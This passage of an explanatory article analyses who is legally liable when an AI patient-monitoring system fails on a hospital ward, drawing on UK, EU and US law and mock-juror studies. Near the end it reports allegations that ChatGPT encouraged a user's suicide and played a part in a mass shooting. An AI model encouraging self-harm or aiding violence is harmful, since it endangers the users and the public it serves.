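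Clinicians and hospitals may also be liable for not using AI. The taskforce thinks a radiologist could be negligent for not using a system that is good at finding tumours. The same reasoning might eventually apply to a hospital that relied on rounds every four hours when a proven system could have monitored patients continuously.

### The hospital's own duty

If the nurse was careless, the hospital is vicariously liable as the employer. The family can also claim against the hospital without blaming the nurse, because a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is non-delegable, which means it remains responsible for their care even when someone else provides part of it. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect in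 the tool was the developer's fault, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide.

According to Mishcon de Reya, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. A non-delegable duty traditionally makes one party liable for another's carelessness, so the family would still have to show that somebody, perhaps the developer, was careless. If the nurse, the hospital and the developer all took reasonable care, a negligence claim would probably fail, even if the AI's output was wrong.

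The hospital could then try to recover the money from the developer through an indemnity in the purchase contract or a claim for contribution. The contract may therefore determine who finally pays, though it makes no difference to the family.

The family's claim over the unchecked alert would be about staffing. US courts often test whether a precaution was reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. On the figures above, the ward leaves about 650 genuine alerts unchecked each year. If only one in 500 of those led to a death, more than one patient would die each year. With a second nurse, who would cost $600 a shift or about $220,000 a year, the ward could check every alert, so the hospital would find it very hard to defend not hiring one.

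The calculation uses figures from the hospital's own alert log. The hospital might reply that the nurse would have found fewer deteriorating patients without the system. That is a good reason to buy the system, but it does not justify managers stopping the rounds or leaving one person to deal with 90 alerts.

### The developer

The taskforce suggests that a developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for human radiologists to detect and likely to cause harm. The same reasoning would apply to the missed case. Drugs that slow the pulse are common among surgical patients, so a developer that never tested the system on people taking them would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. But according to Mandagere, a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the type of failure difficult to predict.

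The developer might also argue that the system made its own decision and so broke the chain of causation. The taskforce compares AI to a child, whose autonomy is limited and whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain.

Proving what would have happened otherwise may be harder, and the statement warns of possible "liability gaps" over causation, the Law Gazette reported. In the missed case, experts could rerun the system on the patient's recorded data with a normal pulse and see whether it raised an alert. If the developer breached a duty to keep those data, a court may treat the family's evidence generously and the developer's critically, because the breach made the facts hard to prove.

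Product liability is an uncertain alternative in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but Clyde & Co doubts that software on its own is a product under that Act. The family might therefore have a product liability claim if the developer had sold the system inside a bedside monitor, but not if the hospital had installed the same software on its own computers. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act's definition of a product.

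### California removes one defence

In California, a jury could divide the fault among the nurse, the hospital and the developer, as the Key Largo jury did with a driver and Tesla. None of the three could argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Since 1 January 2026, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

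Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can offer evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The developer in the missed case can't argue that the system decided on its own not to raise an alert, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that the hospital should not have stopped its rounds.

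The law therefore lets defendants blame the nurse but not the machine. Research on mock jurors suggests this could matter. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) first asked 199 Americans to divide fault between a victim, the company deploying an AI system, the system's user and the system itself, and 36 percent blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again.

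When participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. None of the four scenarios was about a hospital, and a user who types a request into a chatbot has a different job from a nurse. But jurors are unlikely to blame a sleeping patient, so in a hospital case any blame that moved away from the AI might fall mostly on the nurse.

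### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a point still in doubt in England. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for death or injury caused by a defect. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. If the hospital were in the EU and had installed its system in 2025, the older rules would normally apply.

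The Directive would help the family because a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The family must still show that the defect or the link is likely, and the developer can rebut the presumption, although Htin describes it as automatic.

The third way matters most when a human was supervising the system. The developer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the system gave a wrong alert that a better nurse would have questioned, the developer still owes the family full compensation and must seek a contribution from the hospital afterwards. In the Florida crash, the driver's 67 percent share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed, but a nurse's share would not reduce what the developer owes the family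 here.

The family would still have to prove a defect. In the case of the unchecked alert, the software worked, and a court might well find that only the staffing was at fault. The developer's position would be weaker if it had advertised the system as safe with one nurse covering 40 beds, because how a manufacturer presents a product affects what people can expect of it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with claims based on fault, such as one against the hospital. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family suing a hospital over its staffing must therefore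 rely on national negligence rules, which vary by country.

### What the AI Act requires of the person watching

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places separate duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

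Neither article sets a maximum number of patients per nurse. The requirement of necessary support is probably the best basis for an argument about staffing, since a trained nurse with authority to override the system still can't do 900 minutes of work in 720 minutes.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would normally apply to the ward system. The hospital already has a more general duty to help its staff understand AI.

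The Act gives bereaved families no right to compensation, but once its duties apply, a breach could help them in a product liability or negligence claim. If the developer's screen made it impossible to tell why an alert had appeared, a court could presume under the Product Liability Directive that the system was defective, provided the rule the developer broke was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the hospital had not trained the nurse, a judge hearing a negligence claim could treat Article 26 as the minimum a reasonable hospital would do. The family would still have to prove that training would have made a difference.

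Htin objects that laws like this require a human to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. Htin argues that a regulator creates a moral crumple zone by demanding oversight nobody can perform. Htin would make deployers liable if they did not design the work around human limits, for instance by training staff on how the system fails. This rule would suit the version with the wrong alert, because practice on similar cases might have helped the nurse recognise heart failure, but training would not help a nurse who never reached the bed.

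### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

Few cases of this kind have reached a verdict, so the best evidence about juries comes from experiments. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI found and whether participants learned its error rate.

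| What participants learned in the brain case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

An AI system that disagreed with the radiologist hurt the defence much more than one that agreed helped it. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that learning its error rates corrects this assumption.

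Jurors can reasonably count the AI's finding against the radiologist, because it is some evidence that the bleeding was visible. But at trial they see only the disagreement in which the AI was right. No patient sues over a false alert that a nurse correctly dismissed, so a nurse's lawyer would want the jury to hear that 81 of the 90 alerts on the ward each night are false.

How a clinician uses the AI also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the brain scan and the radiologist always missed the bleeding. Nearly 75 percent of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading everything twice takes time,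 which the nurse on the ward lacks. AJMC (2026) points out that the study also leaves open whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. They repeated an American experiment from 2021 and added Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Their 2,808 participants, surveyed in 2023 and 2024, read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

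| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The effects in Germany were less consistent, and some were too small to distinguish from chance. But agreeing with the AI did not lower the average rating for a given dose in any group. Some legal scholars had predicted that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would face more liability, but these results suggest otherwise.

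Together, the experiments suggest that jurors would treat a nurse who followed a wrong alert more leniently than one who dismissed a correct alert. Clinicians may already sense this. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that 32 percent of the 65 radiologists surveyed worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on the Bernstein studies, warns that this pressure leads to extra tests, which patients must pay for and endure. It also makes the human a weaker safeguard, because someone who is afraid to disagree with the AI adds little protection against its errors.

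### When clinicians face prosecution

Most fatal mistakes in hospitals lead to civil claims or professional discipline rather than criminal charges. Criminal cases usually involve an error that prosecutors can present as glaring. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the manslaughter conviction of an anaesthetist who failed to notice for several minutes that his patient's oxygen tube had become disconnected. He was in effect a human monitor for one patient, and a prosecution expert thought a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds.

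The American case of RaDonda Vaught is closer to that of a clinician who dismisses an alert. Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, overrode an electronic medicine cabinet in 2017, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative and missed the warning on the vial. The patient died. Vaught said hospital staff routinely overrode the cabinet. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

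Poor working conditions don't always protect a clinician from criminal liability. In 2015 an English jury convicted a junior doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy. She had been covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed test results.

On the hypothetical ward, the nurse who was busy with other alerts should be safe from conviction, because nobody could have done all the work. The nurse who closed a correct alert from the desk is at more risk, especially if the screen showed dangerously low blood pressure. But if the alert was the 80th of the night and looked like the 70 false ones before it, a jury would probably not find the mistake bad enough to be a crime.

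Prosecutors would have a better case against the English hospital if its senior managers had seen the alert log and left the staffing unchanged. On a corporate manslaughter charge, a jury could consider the lost rounds, the number of beds and the unanswered alerts together. Prosecutors would still have to prove that an earlier visit would have saved this patient, which is difficult when the patient was already seriously ill.

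### Florida and OpenAI

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer with homicide. Florida has come closest to raising the question. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, after widening an investigation of the company to consider possible criminal charges, according to *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (WFSU News, 2026). *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) connects the lawsuit to a mass shooting in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part. In September, Uthmeier asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). The lawsuit and the request are civil.

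In this case, nobody's job was to read the conversation and step in, so OpenAI cannot blame a careless supervisor. It can instead point to the gunman, whose deliberate choice is much more likely to count as an intervening act than a nurse's lapse. There was also no human monitor in *Raine v OpenAI*, a California civil case in which a family argues that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicide. OpenAI answers that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

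To convict a developer of helping a user commit a crime, US prosecutors generally have to prove that the developer meant to help. Just Security compares the cases of Backpage and FedEx. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution ads, edited the ads to disguise them and coached the people placing them, and juries convicted several of its executives. FedEx kept delivering for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer whose chatbot answers everyone's questions in the same way seems closer to FedEx than to Backpage.

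The UK taskforce takes a similar view of civil liability for misuse. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for what a bad actor does with its AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for its developer to be liable.

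WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier will push for a law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. Such a law might make a case like the shooting easier to prosecute, but it would not help much with a death on the ward, where the nurse may have made a mistake but has probably committed no crime that the software could have abetted.
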